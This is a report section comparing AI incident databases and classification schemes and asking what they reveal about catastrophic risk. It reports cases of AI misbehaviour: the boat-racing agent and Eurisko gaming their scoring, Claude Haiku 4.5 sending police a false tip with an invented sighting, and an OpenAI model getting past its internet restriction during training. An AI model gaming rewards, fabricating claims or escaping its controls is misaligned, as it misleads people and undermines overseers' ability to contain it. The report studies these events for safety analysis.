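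In the second step, the model rates the severity of each harm. It receives only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes. The tool stores a short justification for every decision, so a person can look for the source of an error.

MIT's domains describe risks and have no separate categories for deaths, financial losses or damaged property, which policymakers may want to know about. Mylius therefore added ten types of harm based on CSET's framework. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* page describes a severity scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Mylius warns against comparing scores across types of harm, so a 3 for financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical harm.

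The severity scores are fairly rough. Spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by much more in a few. Two points is half the scale, enough to turn a negligible harm into a middling one. The two disagreed more often about qualitative harms, such as toxic content, than about harms the model could quantify. CSET's human annotators had the same difficulty with intangible harm.

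The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed classifications for 988 incidents in July 2026. The table compares them with those on a March 2025 version of the page.

| Risk domain | March 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 157 | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 270 | 261 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 200 | 219 |
| Misinformation | 92 | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 70 | 76 |

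The two remaining domains, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harm, account for only about 40 incidents in July 2026. Misuse grew by 80% in sixteen months, which fits the editors' reports of more scams. The number of system failures fell by nine, although new incidents can only raise it. Some older incidents must therefore have changed category or dropped out, which could have affected the other rows too.

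The domains also mix harms, such as "discrimination", with causes, such as "malicious actors". Each incident appears to get only one domain, so a face recognition system that performs badly on dark skin could count as discrimination or as a system failure, but not both.

Of the 261 incidents classified as system failures, 253 belong to one subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness". An engineer would learn very little from that label, because it covers everything from fatal car crashes to bad translations.

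### One mistranslation under three schemes

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself leaning against a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police read the automatic translation and arrested him, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*. Arabic speakers told the newspaper *Haaretz* that Facebook's transliteration looked like the verb "to hurt" but was not a real word.

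This is incident 72 in the AI Incident Database. The Japanese version of its page, *インシデント 72*, includes labels from all three schemes. Pittaras and McGregor also use the incident as their main example, so the technology and failure labels in the table come from their paper.

| Scheme | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2023 edition | Police arrested a man and questioned him for several hours; an intangible harm occurred | Why the translation was wrong |
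| GMF | A translation system using a neural network; biased and limited training data | The arrest |
| MIT | An AI caused the harm unintentionally after deployment, through a lack of capability or robustness | The arrest, and that the system was a translator |

The cause in the GMF row is partly a guess. The annotator commented that the Arabic dialect was "presumably" not represented well enough in the training data. The label still gives an engineer something to investigate. CSET's record would be more useful to a civil rights lawyer, who wouldn't need to know how the translator worked to argue that police should not have relied on it.

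None of the three has a label for the police's decision to trust the translation. CSET's 2021 edition had fields that might have captured it, but the annotators classed the system as highly autonomous and not used by the public sector. Both labels are right for Facebook's translator, which posted its output without human approval, but would be wrong for the police's use of it, since officers read the translation and chose to make an arrest. Hoffmann's later mechanisms would fit better, because the incident could count as both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight.

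### Coverage and agreement

Automation has given the MIT scheme by far the widest coverage.

| Scheme | Who classifies | Incidents covered | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 edition | People | 100 | None |
| CSET, 2023 edition | Two people independently, followed by peer review | More than 200 | None |
| GMF | Experts | 41 at first, later at least 74 | None |
| MIT | A language model | 988 | Severity differs from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents |

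The figure of 74 is a minimum because it counts only incidents with the most common "known" technology label, visual object detection. Even the MIT scheme covered only about three-fifths of the database in July 2026, when incident numbers had passed 1,600.

Without agreement figures, it is hard to know how far to trust the human labels. CSET's process should catch many mistakes, but a reader can't tell whether its two annotators initially agreed on 95% of incidents or 60%. Abercrombie and colleagues did measure agreement when they tested AIAAIC's harm taxonomy. Pittaras and McGregor hoped to use disagreement as information, because they expected annotators to disagree most about systems whose failures are hard to diagnose. That could be valuable, but only if someone publishes how much annotators disagree.

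The MIT figure compares the language model's severity rating with one human rating. Two people might differ about as often, so the figure doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than people. It also doesn't show how often the model chooses the wrong domain or cause.

On the AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* page, the model classifies the Uber crash as happening after deployment. The scheme defines deployment as use by end users rather than only by developers, and Uber was still testing the car, so a human who knew the definition would probably have chosen "pre-deployment". Only 22 of the 988 incidents have that label, but the true number could be much higher if the model often treats tests on public roads as deployment.

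Researchers who want to combine harms with causes have even fewer incidents to work with, because they can compare CSET's tangible harms with GMF's technical failures only for incidents that both groups have classified. That can't be much more than 200 of the more than 1,800 incidents in the database by November 2026. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes CSET's 2023 edition, GMF and MIT as the schemes in use, but not the 2021 edition, in which the same annotators recorded both severity and cause.

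### Why causes are harder to record

A journalist can usually find out who was hurt by asking the victim, the family or the police. Finding out why a system failed typically requires its code, data or logs, which belong to a company that may expect a lawsuit. Hoffmann and Frase note that developers rarely publish how they built their systems, so reports in the AI Incident Database often lack technical details. Even the company may not know why its system failed, since the workings of deep neural networks remain opaque.

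The headlines of the 25 reports on the Uber crash show what this means for an annotator. Eight are about the safety driver, and six of those mention that she was reportedly watching or streaming a show. Only one mentions that the software didn't account for jaywalkers. The driver's distraction was also an important cause, and police phone records were enough to reveal it. The software flaw became public nearly 20 months after Herzberg's death, and only because the US has an agency with the power to investigate crashes.

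Most AI incidents have no such investigator. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for people with disabilities cut those hours drastically, even for many whose needs had not changed. The people affected knew about the harm at once and complained, but according to Hoffmann, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The software had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated care for more than 19% of the people in the program.

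Even broad questions about cause can be impossible to answer from outside. Hoffmann could not tell, in 48 of the 200 incidents in her sample, whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. A regulator would need to know which, because misuse of general models calls for better safeguards, while a tool built to do harm, such as a "nudify" app, might call for a ban.

CSET's 2021 edition seems to contradict this. Its annotators marked the cause as unknown in 22 of 100 incidents, but in 44 they were unsure whether harm had occurred or had only nearly occurred. This is probably because its three causes are so broad that an annotator can often infer one from the system's behavior. For example, Facebook clearly did not want its software to translate "good morning" as a threat, which is enough for the "specification" label but doesn't help an engineer fix the translator. The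 result also shows that harm is easy to record only when it is tangible.

### The case for harm categories

Harm categories are useful even when everyone knows the cause. Courts and regulators deal with particular kinds of damage, so a lawyer looking for similar cases will search for injuries, lost income or violations of rights. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also a list of harms.

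Classifications by harm also help people who want to know whether AI is treating them unfairly. CSET's annotators recorded the basis of unequal treatment in the incidents they classified. The most common were race, with 43 incidents, and sex, with 21, while disability was the basis in 11. GMF might label many of the same cases "distributional bias". That label could help a developer correct the training data, but it wouldn't show a disability group which incidents concerned its members.

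Some harms have no technical cause. If Starbucks' scheduling software worked as its designers intended, a search for faults would miss the workers' problem, but a category for lost income would include it.

Harm categories can also group cases that look unrelated to an engineer. Hoffmann counted at least eleven incidents in the database in which faulty face recognition led to a wrongful arrest. Face recognition has little in common with Facebook's translator, and their flaws would need different repairs. But a rule requiring police to confirm an AI system's output before arresting anyone might have prevented many of these arrests, including that of the man who wrote "good morning".

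## Eight events tested against each definition

The inclusion rules described so far would let in quite different events, and editors can only classify the events they let in. Applying every rule to the same eight events shows where the rules differ. Five of the events date from 1982 to 2016, two are from 2026, and one is an example from the AI Incident Database's guide for editors. Most of the events are older than the rules, so the test assumes every rule had always applied.

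Eurisko, the Soviet alarm and AlphaGo's defeat appeared earlier in this report. The Tesla crash killed a man in Florida in May 2016. His car was on Autopilot, which steers and brakes on highways, when a truck turned across the road. Neither he nor the car braked. In the guide's example, a scammer clones a voice and persuades someone to send money, but a bank employee stops the transfer. The other three events take longer to explain.

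### The boat, the police tip and the training run

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI rewarded the program for its points, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it went around in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more on average than human players.

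The false police tip came from an automated test. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its tip form, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. The model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page had no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes this wording from Anthropic's account. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out filling in forms.

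The site's records showed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned about it from Anthropic on October 7, almost 12 weeks later. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the tip among cases with "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

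The last event took place at OpenAI on September 20, 2026. A research model was training on a web search task, and OpenAI had limited it to a stored copy of the web so that it couldn't reach the live internet. The model got past this restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a news agency story. OpenAI's safety case, its argument for why the training was safe, had relied on the model being unable to get online and on monitoring to catch it if it did.

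The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company decided later that month to keep its frontier models off the internet throughout training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also mentions a kill switch that failed, possibly in a different event. As far as the news reports show, the model did no damage outside OpenAI.

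### The verdicts

| Event | 2016 timeline | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko learns to cheat (1982) | Listed | Out | Out | Neither | No |
| Soviet false missile alarm (1983) | Listed | Near harm | Probably in | Serious hazard | No |
| Boat-racing agent (2016) | Arguable | Out | Out | Neither | No |
| AlphaGo loses a game (2016) | Listed | Out | Out | Neither | No |
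| Fatal Tesla crash (2016) | Listed | Incident | In | Serious incident | No |
| Voice-cloning scam stopped at the bank | Out | Near harm | In, if publicized | Hazard | No |
| Claude's false police tip (2026) | Probably in | Probably near harm | In | Hazard | No |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet (2026) | Arguable | Issue | In | Hazard | Probably not |

"Listed" means the event is on the timeline Yampolskiy and Spellchecker published in 2016. The other verdicts are inferences from the rules, and the people who run the records might decide differently. The scam can't be in any database, because it is only an example.

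An event can also meet a rule without anyone recording it. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the AI Incident Database may underrepresent harm inside private organizations. The public knows about the two events from 2026 because the companies disclosed them, and the police had Claude's tip in their records for weeks without noticing it. California's reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check what either company told the state.

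The Tesla crash is the easiest case. The timeline lists it, and all three databases' rules clearly cover a death. Even here, failure is harder to establish than harm. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call the car "self driving", whereas Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use "driver assistance systems" when the driver remains responsible for supervision, and not to treat marketing labels as technical conclusions. If Tesla expected the driver to watch the road, someone could argue that missing a truck was within the system's known limits and that the failure was the driver's. The crash would still qualify for the databases, because the driver would probably have braked or steered himself if the car had not been doing it for him.

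The death may also have influenced which crash the timeline included. In their introduction, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite a May 2016 news story about another Tesla that crashed on Autopilot. They left that crash off the list and included the fatal one, although none of their rules mentions harm.

### Cheating that hurts nobody

Eurisko, the boat and AlphaGo's defeat interested people who collected failures, but none of the three databases has much reason to include them. Eurisko and the boat program misbehaved in front of the researchers who built them. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that occur only in testing, though an editor might accept a paper about the boat as an issue, since the boat's behavior shows a weakness that could matter elsewhere.

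The boat is a doubtful case even for the timeline. It fits Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's idea of a failure. They describe systems that fail during learning because they pick up a function that is only correlated with the one their designers wanted, and points in *CoastRunners* are correlated with racing well. But a failure must also be the first of its kind. Elsewhere in the paper they mention a program that rode a bicycle in circles, which did much the same thing as the boat years earlier.

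Yampolskiy apparently didn't read his rule that strictly. OpenAI described the boat in December 2016, two months after he wrote up the timeline, and his 2020 reprint includes a program that won a game without finishing the course. If that program is the boat, he considered it different enough from the bicycle to count as new. Someone else applying the same written rule could reasonably have left the boat out.

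Under the OECD's definition, the boat would be a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. The program could only play a video game, so it could not hurt anyone. The mistake behind it, rewarding a substitute for the real goal, could hurt someone if a company repeated it while training a delivery robot, but the harm would then come from the robot, a different system with different developers. If that possibility made the boat a hazard, almost any programming error would be one too, since somebody could repeat it somewhere dangerous.

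The OECD's monitor might still have picked up the boat indirectly. Its language models have classified famous scientists' forecasts as hazards, so a newspaper interview in which an expert cited the boat as a warning about future AI would have been more likely to be included than the boat itself.

AlphaGo's defeat in one game is the clearest exclusion, since AlphaGo won the match and DeepMind's reputation improved. The OECD counts damage to a company's reputation as harm, so a loss that hurt DeepMind's reputation could in theory be an AI incident.

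### When the software works

By contrast, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker would exclude the voice-cloning scam because the scammer meant to do harm, while every database would accept it in some form. If the cloning software had instead produced a voice nothing like the real person's and the victim had hung up, that would be a failure of intended intelligence, and Yampolskiy could have listed the first case of it. The databases would have little to record, because the software's failure would have stopped the fraud.

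If Yampolskiy had kept his timeline up to date under his original rules, it would therefore leave out most of the scams that fill the AI Incident Database's recent roundups. The later databases record AI's growing usefulness to criminals as well as its mistakes.

Atherton and McGregor say a scam incident can begin when someone uses the deceptive material on a target, before any money moves, so the database can count the foiled transfer as near harm. The OECD would class the same event as a hazard because the victim kept the money.

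That verdict would change if the call caused distress. Scammers often pretend to be a relative in trouble, and a grandmother who believed for an hour that her grandson was in jail might suffer psychological harm. The OECD's definition covers mental health, so the event could be an incident even though she lost no money. The label might depend on whether a reporter asked her how she felt or only wrote about the bank. AIAAIC's distinction between actual and potential harm has the same weakness.

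### Who or what prevented the harm?

The definitions differ most on events where something intervened before the worst could happen, as it did in four of the eight. A Soviet duty officer doubted the alarm, a bank employee stopped the transfer, the police site marked Claude's tip as spam, and OpenAI stopped its own training run.

The rescue makes no difference to the timeline, because the system failed either way. The OECD classes an event with no harm as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm, no matter who prevented it. AIAAIC's editors would mainly consider whether the event caused harm or a public dispute. The AI Incident Database's editors have to decide whether whatever prevented the harm was part of the AI system. If it was a built-in safeguard that worked as designed, the event usually doesn't count as near harm.

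#### The duty officer

The 1983 alarm seems to qualify as near harm only if the officer was outside the warning system. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organizational workflows, and the Soviet military had assigned the officer to assess alarms. On this reading, he was a built-in safeguard that worked, so the alarm would not qualify even though it might have contributed to a nuclear war.

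The editors would presumably dispute that conclusion, and they would have a good argument that the safeguard wasn't really working as designed. The outcome depended on one man's judgment, and another officer on the same shift might have passed the alarm on as real.

However, the same argument would apply to many other human checks. Under the guide, a legal precedent invented by AI normally isn't an incident if a lawyer catches it before filing, even though a busier lawyer might have missed it. As with the false missile alarm, a professional whose job was to check the output did so. The main difference is that the alarm was already live, while the precedent was still in a draft. The size of the possible harm probably also influences people's intuitions, but it isn't part of the guide's test for near harm.

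Severity does matter under the OECD's scheme, so the alarm would be a serious hazard. AIAAIC could include it because its repository covers automation as well as AI. The Soviet authorities also kept the alarm secret for years, and secrecy is one thing that makes a case interesting to AIAAIC.

#### The spam label

Claude's tip meets the AI Incident Database's requirement for an outside intervention more easily, because the police's own website marked it as spam without Anthropic's involvement. The rule excluding errors that stay inside testing doesn't apply, since the tip reached a real police website. The editors have accepted a comparable case, incident 1828, in which agents under evaluation targeted Epoch AI.

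It is less clear that the tip could readily have caused harm. It described nobody, so it could hardly have led police to the wrong person. A detective who read it would have lost some time, but police departments receive plenty of useless tips from people, and the lost time may be no more than ordinary inconvenience. However, Atherton and McGregor list unauthorized action and procedural burden among the things that can make a chatbot's output an incident. The police also pointed out that unsolved cases involve "grieving families". A false witness statement in a murder case, even a vague one, seems worse than a typical chatbot error.

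An editor would therefore probably classify the event as a near harm, but could reasonably reject it. AIAAIC's editors would find the decision easier, because the police complained publicly about how long they had waited to hear of the tip, and AIAAIC is particularly interested in controversies that secrecy has made worse.

The harm wouldn't matter under Yampolskiy's definition. The model invented a sighting, which is a failure of the intelligence Anthropic meant it to have, and nobody intended the result. Chatbots had been inventing facts for years by 2026, so the tip would qualify only as the first false report an AI made to the police on its own initiative. As with the boat, whether that is a new kind of failure depends on how narrowly the list-keeper defines a kind.

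#### The paused training run

The OpenAI event is the hardest of the eight to classify, because one safeguard failed and OpenAI then intervened. If the "system" is the model alone, stopping the run was an external intervention. If the system includes OpenAI's restrictions, monitoring and staff, the company contained its own problem. The guide supports the broader reading, since it counts workflows and operators as part of the system.

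Either way, the editors would need a credible chain of events leading toward harm. According to their guide, an attempted exploit can count as near harm if it put a real target in danger, but not every blocked probe does. Anyone can use a public chatbot, and reaching one is not close to hurting somebody. The event fits better as an issue, which is a sign of possible future harm.

The database would probably give an incident number to a police tip that nobody read, but not to an escape that led OpenAI to halt work on its most capable models. The editors look at how close an event came to hurting someone, whereas OpenAI paused because the escape showed that an assumption in its safety case was false. The escape would have shown this even if the model had done nothing with its access.

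Better safeguards would make such events even less likely to enter the database. OpenAI says a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of being told to. If another model escapes and the system halts it in time, an editor will have a stronger argument that a built-in safeguard contained the event. Under the OECD's definition, the event would still be a hazard, although a skeptic might say the safeguard had made harm implausible.

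The OECD's own monitor might not follow this definition. It lists the entry that included GPT-6's break-in to a simulated network as an "incident", even though that test had less contact with the outside world than either the false tip or the training run. A researcher who assumed that every contained event in the monitor is labeled a hazard would miscount.

### Nothing to report in California

None of the eight events is clearly a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law covers only general-purpose models from developers who use enormous amounts of computing power, so the five events from before 2017, including the death in the Tesla, don't qualify. The scam wouldn't qualify even if the scammer had used a frontier model, because it didn't injure anyone and was far from catastrophic.

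The law was written for developers like Anthropic, but its clause on deception applies only when a model deceives its developer, and Claude's tip misled the police. The clause on loss of control requires a death or an injury, so it would not apply to the tip or the OpenAI model.

The OpenAI event comes closest, because the model got around its developer's controls. It also happened in training, so the exemption for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply. But the event counts only if the model used "deceptive techniques", and finding a way past a restriction isn't necessarily deceptive. The case would be stronger if the model had also hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI would still have to conclude that the event demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

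OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes its processes under the California law, covers some models in internal use where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI therefore treats this risk as relevant to the law, even though an actual case may not be reportable.

The result might be different under the two bills in Congress. Obernolte's bill would require a report on any loss of control but doesn't define the term, so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of a model it could switch off. Moran's bill would leave less room for this argument because it lists attempts to bypass safeguards as reportable in themselves. It would apply only if the Commerce Department had decided that the bill covered the model.

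SB 53's clause on deception could also bring back a kind of failure that the databases leave out. Eurisko's cheating rule misled the scoring system Lenat used to tell good rules from bad ones. If a frontier model misled its developer's monitoring in a similar way, and the risk was great enough, the developer would have to report it to California even if the model had harmed no one.

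## What the records can say about catastrophic risk

The false Soviet missile alarm of 1983 is one of the few events in any of these records that came close to killing millions of people. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe therefore have to reason from smaller events. The shift from recording failures to recording harms may have made this harder, because the early lists included failures that served as warnings but caused no harm, and the databases now mostly exclude them.

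### What a forecaster needs

Forecasting a rare disaster requires four kinds of information: exposure, precursors, causes and the severe tail. Forecasters use exposure to convert counts into rates, and they count precursors when disasters are too rare to count. Causes help show whether a precursor could have led to something worse and whether a later repair has removed the danger. The severe tail describes how quickly events become rarer as they become more harmful.

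An engineer could probably get all four for the delivery robot. The company knows how many crossings its robots reach and could find out how many they miss. Someone can inspect the paint, and hospitals have long records of how badly collisions injure pedestrians. The table applies the same standard to the AI records. Its ratings are judgments based on each record's rules and fields.

| | 2016 timeline | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
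|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | None | None | None | None, only a share of AI news |
| Precursors | Fair: seven of 16 entries are harmless | Partial: near harms and issues | Weak: potential harms that became public | Partial: hazards, mixed with forecasts |
| Causes | Weak: one line per entry | Partial: outside schemes classify some incidents | Weak: no cause field in 2022 | Weak: short summaries of news stories |
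| Severe tail | Weak: one near-catastrophe | Weak: rough severity scores | Weak: kinds of harm without severity | Weak: broad labels |

The timeline covers only precursors well, and even there, one of its seven harmless entries is AlphaGo's lost game, which is a weak warning. Calculating a rate from any of the four records requires outside data on exposure.

### The harmless failures

People who worry about losing control of AI would particularly want a record of cases like Eurisko's cheating and the boat that circled a lagoon, because a far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal in the same way could do enormous damage. A forecaster who used only the databases' incidents would miss these cases.

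The databases record some events that caused no harm as issues or hazards. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers an event that "causes or potentially causes harm", provided it becomes public.

Developers and outside evaluators now run tests to see whether models cheat, deceive or evade restrictions. When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, a document that describes what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. System cards and evaluation reports now contain many more examples of cheating, deception and evasion than the early lists did.

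Test records can also show how many chances a model had to fail, which the lists of failures did not. If an evaluator runs a test 1,000 times and the model cheats in 30 runs, the rate is 3%, and the evaluator can repeat the test on the next model.

Test results also have gaps. Developers decide what to publish, and they change their tests as models improve, which can make it hard to track one measure over time. Models may also behave differently with real users than in tests, and monitoring of real use is imperfect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Neither the databases nor the system cards provide a public record of harmless failures in ordinary use, which would help forecasters.

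### Capability

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted that failures would become more frequent and severe in proportion to AI's capability. Testing this would require a measure of each system's capability, which the databases don't record. That looks like a serious omission for anyone interested in future systems.

But the timeline didn't record capability either. It gave only a year and a short description for each entry, and listed systems of very different ability under the same year.

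The AI Incident Database probably makes the test slightly easier, because editors now name the product or model involved when they can, and a researcher could then look up that model's benchmark scores. But Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so a system from 2022 may differ technically from one with the same name in 2026. Editors also don't have to add missing system names when they revise older entries, and in many scams nobody knows which model the criminals used.

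### More incidents or more use?

A third complaint about the databases is that their totals depend on news coverage and how widely AI is used, so they can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Atherton and McGregor largely agree. They say in their guide that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports are likely to be overrepresented, and they tell researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. The timeline had the same problem on a smaller scale.

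The choice of database also greatly affects how large a problem appears. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed children or credibly threatened to. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database, though some events may have appeared in more than one database.

The number of reported harms depends partly on exposure, or how much people use a system. Suppose people have ten million conversations with a chatbot in one year, and 1,000 lead to a reported harm. The next year they have 100 million conversations, and 10,000 lead to a reported harm. The count has grown tenfold, but the rate is still one in 10,000. If journalists had also become twice as likely to report each harm, the count would have grown twentyfold and the chatbot would seem twice as dangerous.

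The risk of catastrophe can grow even if the rate of harm per conversation stays the same. If each conversation had the same tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, ten times as many conversations would make a disaster about ten times as likely that year. The rate is the right measure of how safe a chatbot is, but a government worried about catastrophe also has to consider how much people use the chatbot.

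*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to separate harm from exposure in a real case. It estimates how many chatbot conversations involved Americans seeking support about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged such acts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
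| Conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The researchers classed the trend as "mitigating", meaning that more people were exposed but each conversation was less likely to go badly. Their simulation gave this label a probability of only 58.6%. The estimate of lower risk per conversation comes from OpenAI's published figures on how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations, not from incident records. The researchers applied these figures to all chatbots. The AI Incident Database had just two fully matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

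The method works less well for deliberate harm. The researchers could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. This seriously limits forecasts of catastrophic misuse, since exposure depends in large part on how many people are trying to misuse a model.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a news-based record can be checked against mandatory reports. Companies that test them on California's roads must report collisions within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares California's collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

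The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.199. The researchers also used each series to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. (They give the period as 85 months, but the dates cover only 74, so the exact percentages may be off.)

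The comparison makes the database look somewhat worse than it should, because the database includes crashes outside California and Tesla crashes with a human supervising, while the state's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. But the result still suggests that a forecaster shouldn't use the database to track monthly changes in danger.

When Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by miles driven, the rate appeared to fall. They took this as a sign that the number of incidents was explained by more driving rather than more dangerous driving. They may be right, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274) and could easily be due to chance.

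### Forecasts from incident counts

Some researchers have used the counts to make forecasts anyway. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, used the OECD monitor's monthly totals from January 2018 to October 2024. The totals rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to over 500 in late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. The researchers projected them forward with exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent months more weight than older ones. They describe three scenarios for 2030:

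- If adoption goes unchecked, incidents could exceed 2,500 a month.
- With moderate growth, they would reach about 1,000 a month.
- Under strong regulation, they would decline after 2025, possibly to below the level at the time of the forecast.

These scenarios cover most of what could happen, and past totals can't show how much difference regulation would make. The totals also include hazards, so a month with many expert warnings would raise the forecast. The monitor added roughly 670 entries a month between June and early December 2026, well within the range it had reached by early 2024. However, the OECD introduced a new method in November 2024, just after the forecast's data ended, so it is hard to tell whether growth has really slowed.

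Abraham and colleagues also used their model to forecast that self-driving cars would return from "rapid expansion" to a calmer phase, as had happened after earlier crises. Their deepfake analysis used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Since nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, they estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub. They found that incidents shifted to a persistently higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, but three models gave conflicting forecasts of what would happen next.

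Computer security has a similar problem. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to predict how often people would report seeing particular software vulnerabilities. A standard time-series model was unreliable because the sightings were sparse and came in bursts. For short-term forecasts, they suggest simpler curves that assume activity fades over time. Many kinds of AI incident are at least as sparse. The AI Incident Database had no self-driving incidents in 57% of the months that Abraham and colleagues studied.

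Even an accurate forecast of this kind would predict only how many entries a record will gain. If someone knew that the OECD would list 1,000 events a month in 2030, they still wouldn't know whether any of them would be a catastrophe.

### How quickly do larger harms become rarer?

To get from ordinary incidents to catastrophes, a forecaster needs a rule for how the chance of a harm falls as its size increases. One common choice is a power law. Among incidents that reach some threshold of harm, the chance that one exceeds *k* times the threshold is

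P(harm > *k* × threshold) = *k*^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly the chance falls. The table uses exponents of 1 and 1.5 as illustrations, not estimates for AI.

| Size of harm | Chance if α = 1 | Chance if α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 32 |
| 100 times | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

Suppose the threshold is one death and 1,000 incidents a year reach it. An incident that killed more than a million people would then happen about once every 1,000 years if the exponent were 1, and about once every million years if it were 1.5. That difference could determine whether a government spends heavily to prevent such an incident or ignores the risk.

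A small set of incidents may not show whether the exponent is 1 or 1.5. Out of 20 incidents, an average of two would exceed ten times the threshold if the exponent is 1, and about 0.6 if it is 1.5. Seeing exactly one would be unsurprising either way, since the probability is 27% with an exponent of 1 and 34% with an exponent of 1.5.

Two hundred carefully measured incidents would usually be enough, because the expected numbers would be 20 and about six. But incidents reported in the news are a biased sample. If the true exponent were 1.5 and a harm 100 times as large were ten times as likely to make the news, the reported incidents would follow a power law with an exponent of 1. A forecaster who used that exponent would overestimate the chance of the million-death incident a thousandfold, and collecting more news stories would not correct the error.

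Even a perfect estimate from small harms would be useless for predicting large ones if the large ones followed a different pattern. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) deals with this problem in cyber insurance. There are too few large losses to test for a power law, so the researchers assert that small losses ("kittens") and large ones ("cats") come from the same distribution, and examine whether one power law could plausibly describe both. Combining them provides enough data for the test, but most of the data are about small losses.

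Another approach is to borrow data from systems without AI. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses the example of a warehouse robot. The forecaster starts with the known distribution for mechanical robots and adds a small probability, ε, that the AI version fails in a much more extreme way. Experts choose ε and how severe the extreme failures can be, then revise both as evidence comes in. This makes the assumptions easy to see, but until an extreme failure happens, the estimated chance of catastrophe is largely the experts' opinion.

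According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), incidents per unit of AI use seem to be falling while the largest losses are rising. A prominent case in 2022 involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, whereas by 2026 a growing number of lawsuits alleged wrongful death. The largest losses are a practical concern for insurers, who normally reduce their risk by covering many customers. This stops working if one loss can exceed everything else they insure. If these trends are real, ordinary use of AI could become safer while a catastrophe becomes more likely.

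### Scoring nuclear near-accidents

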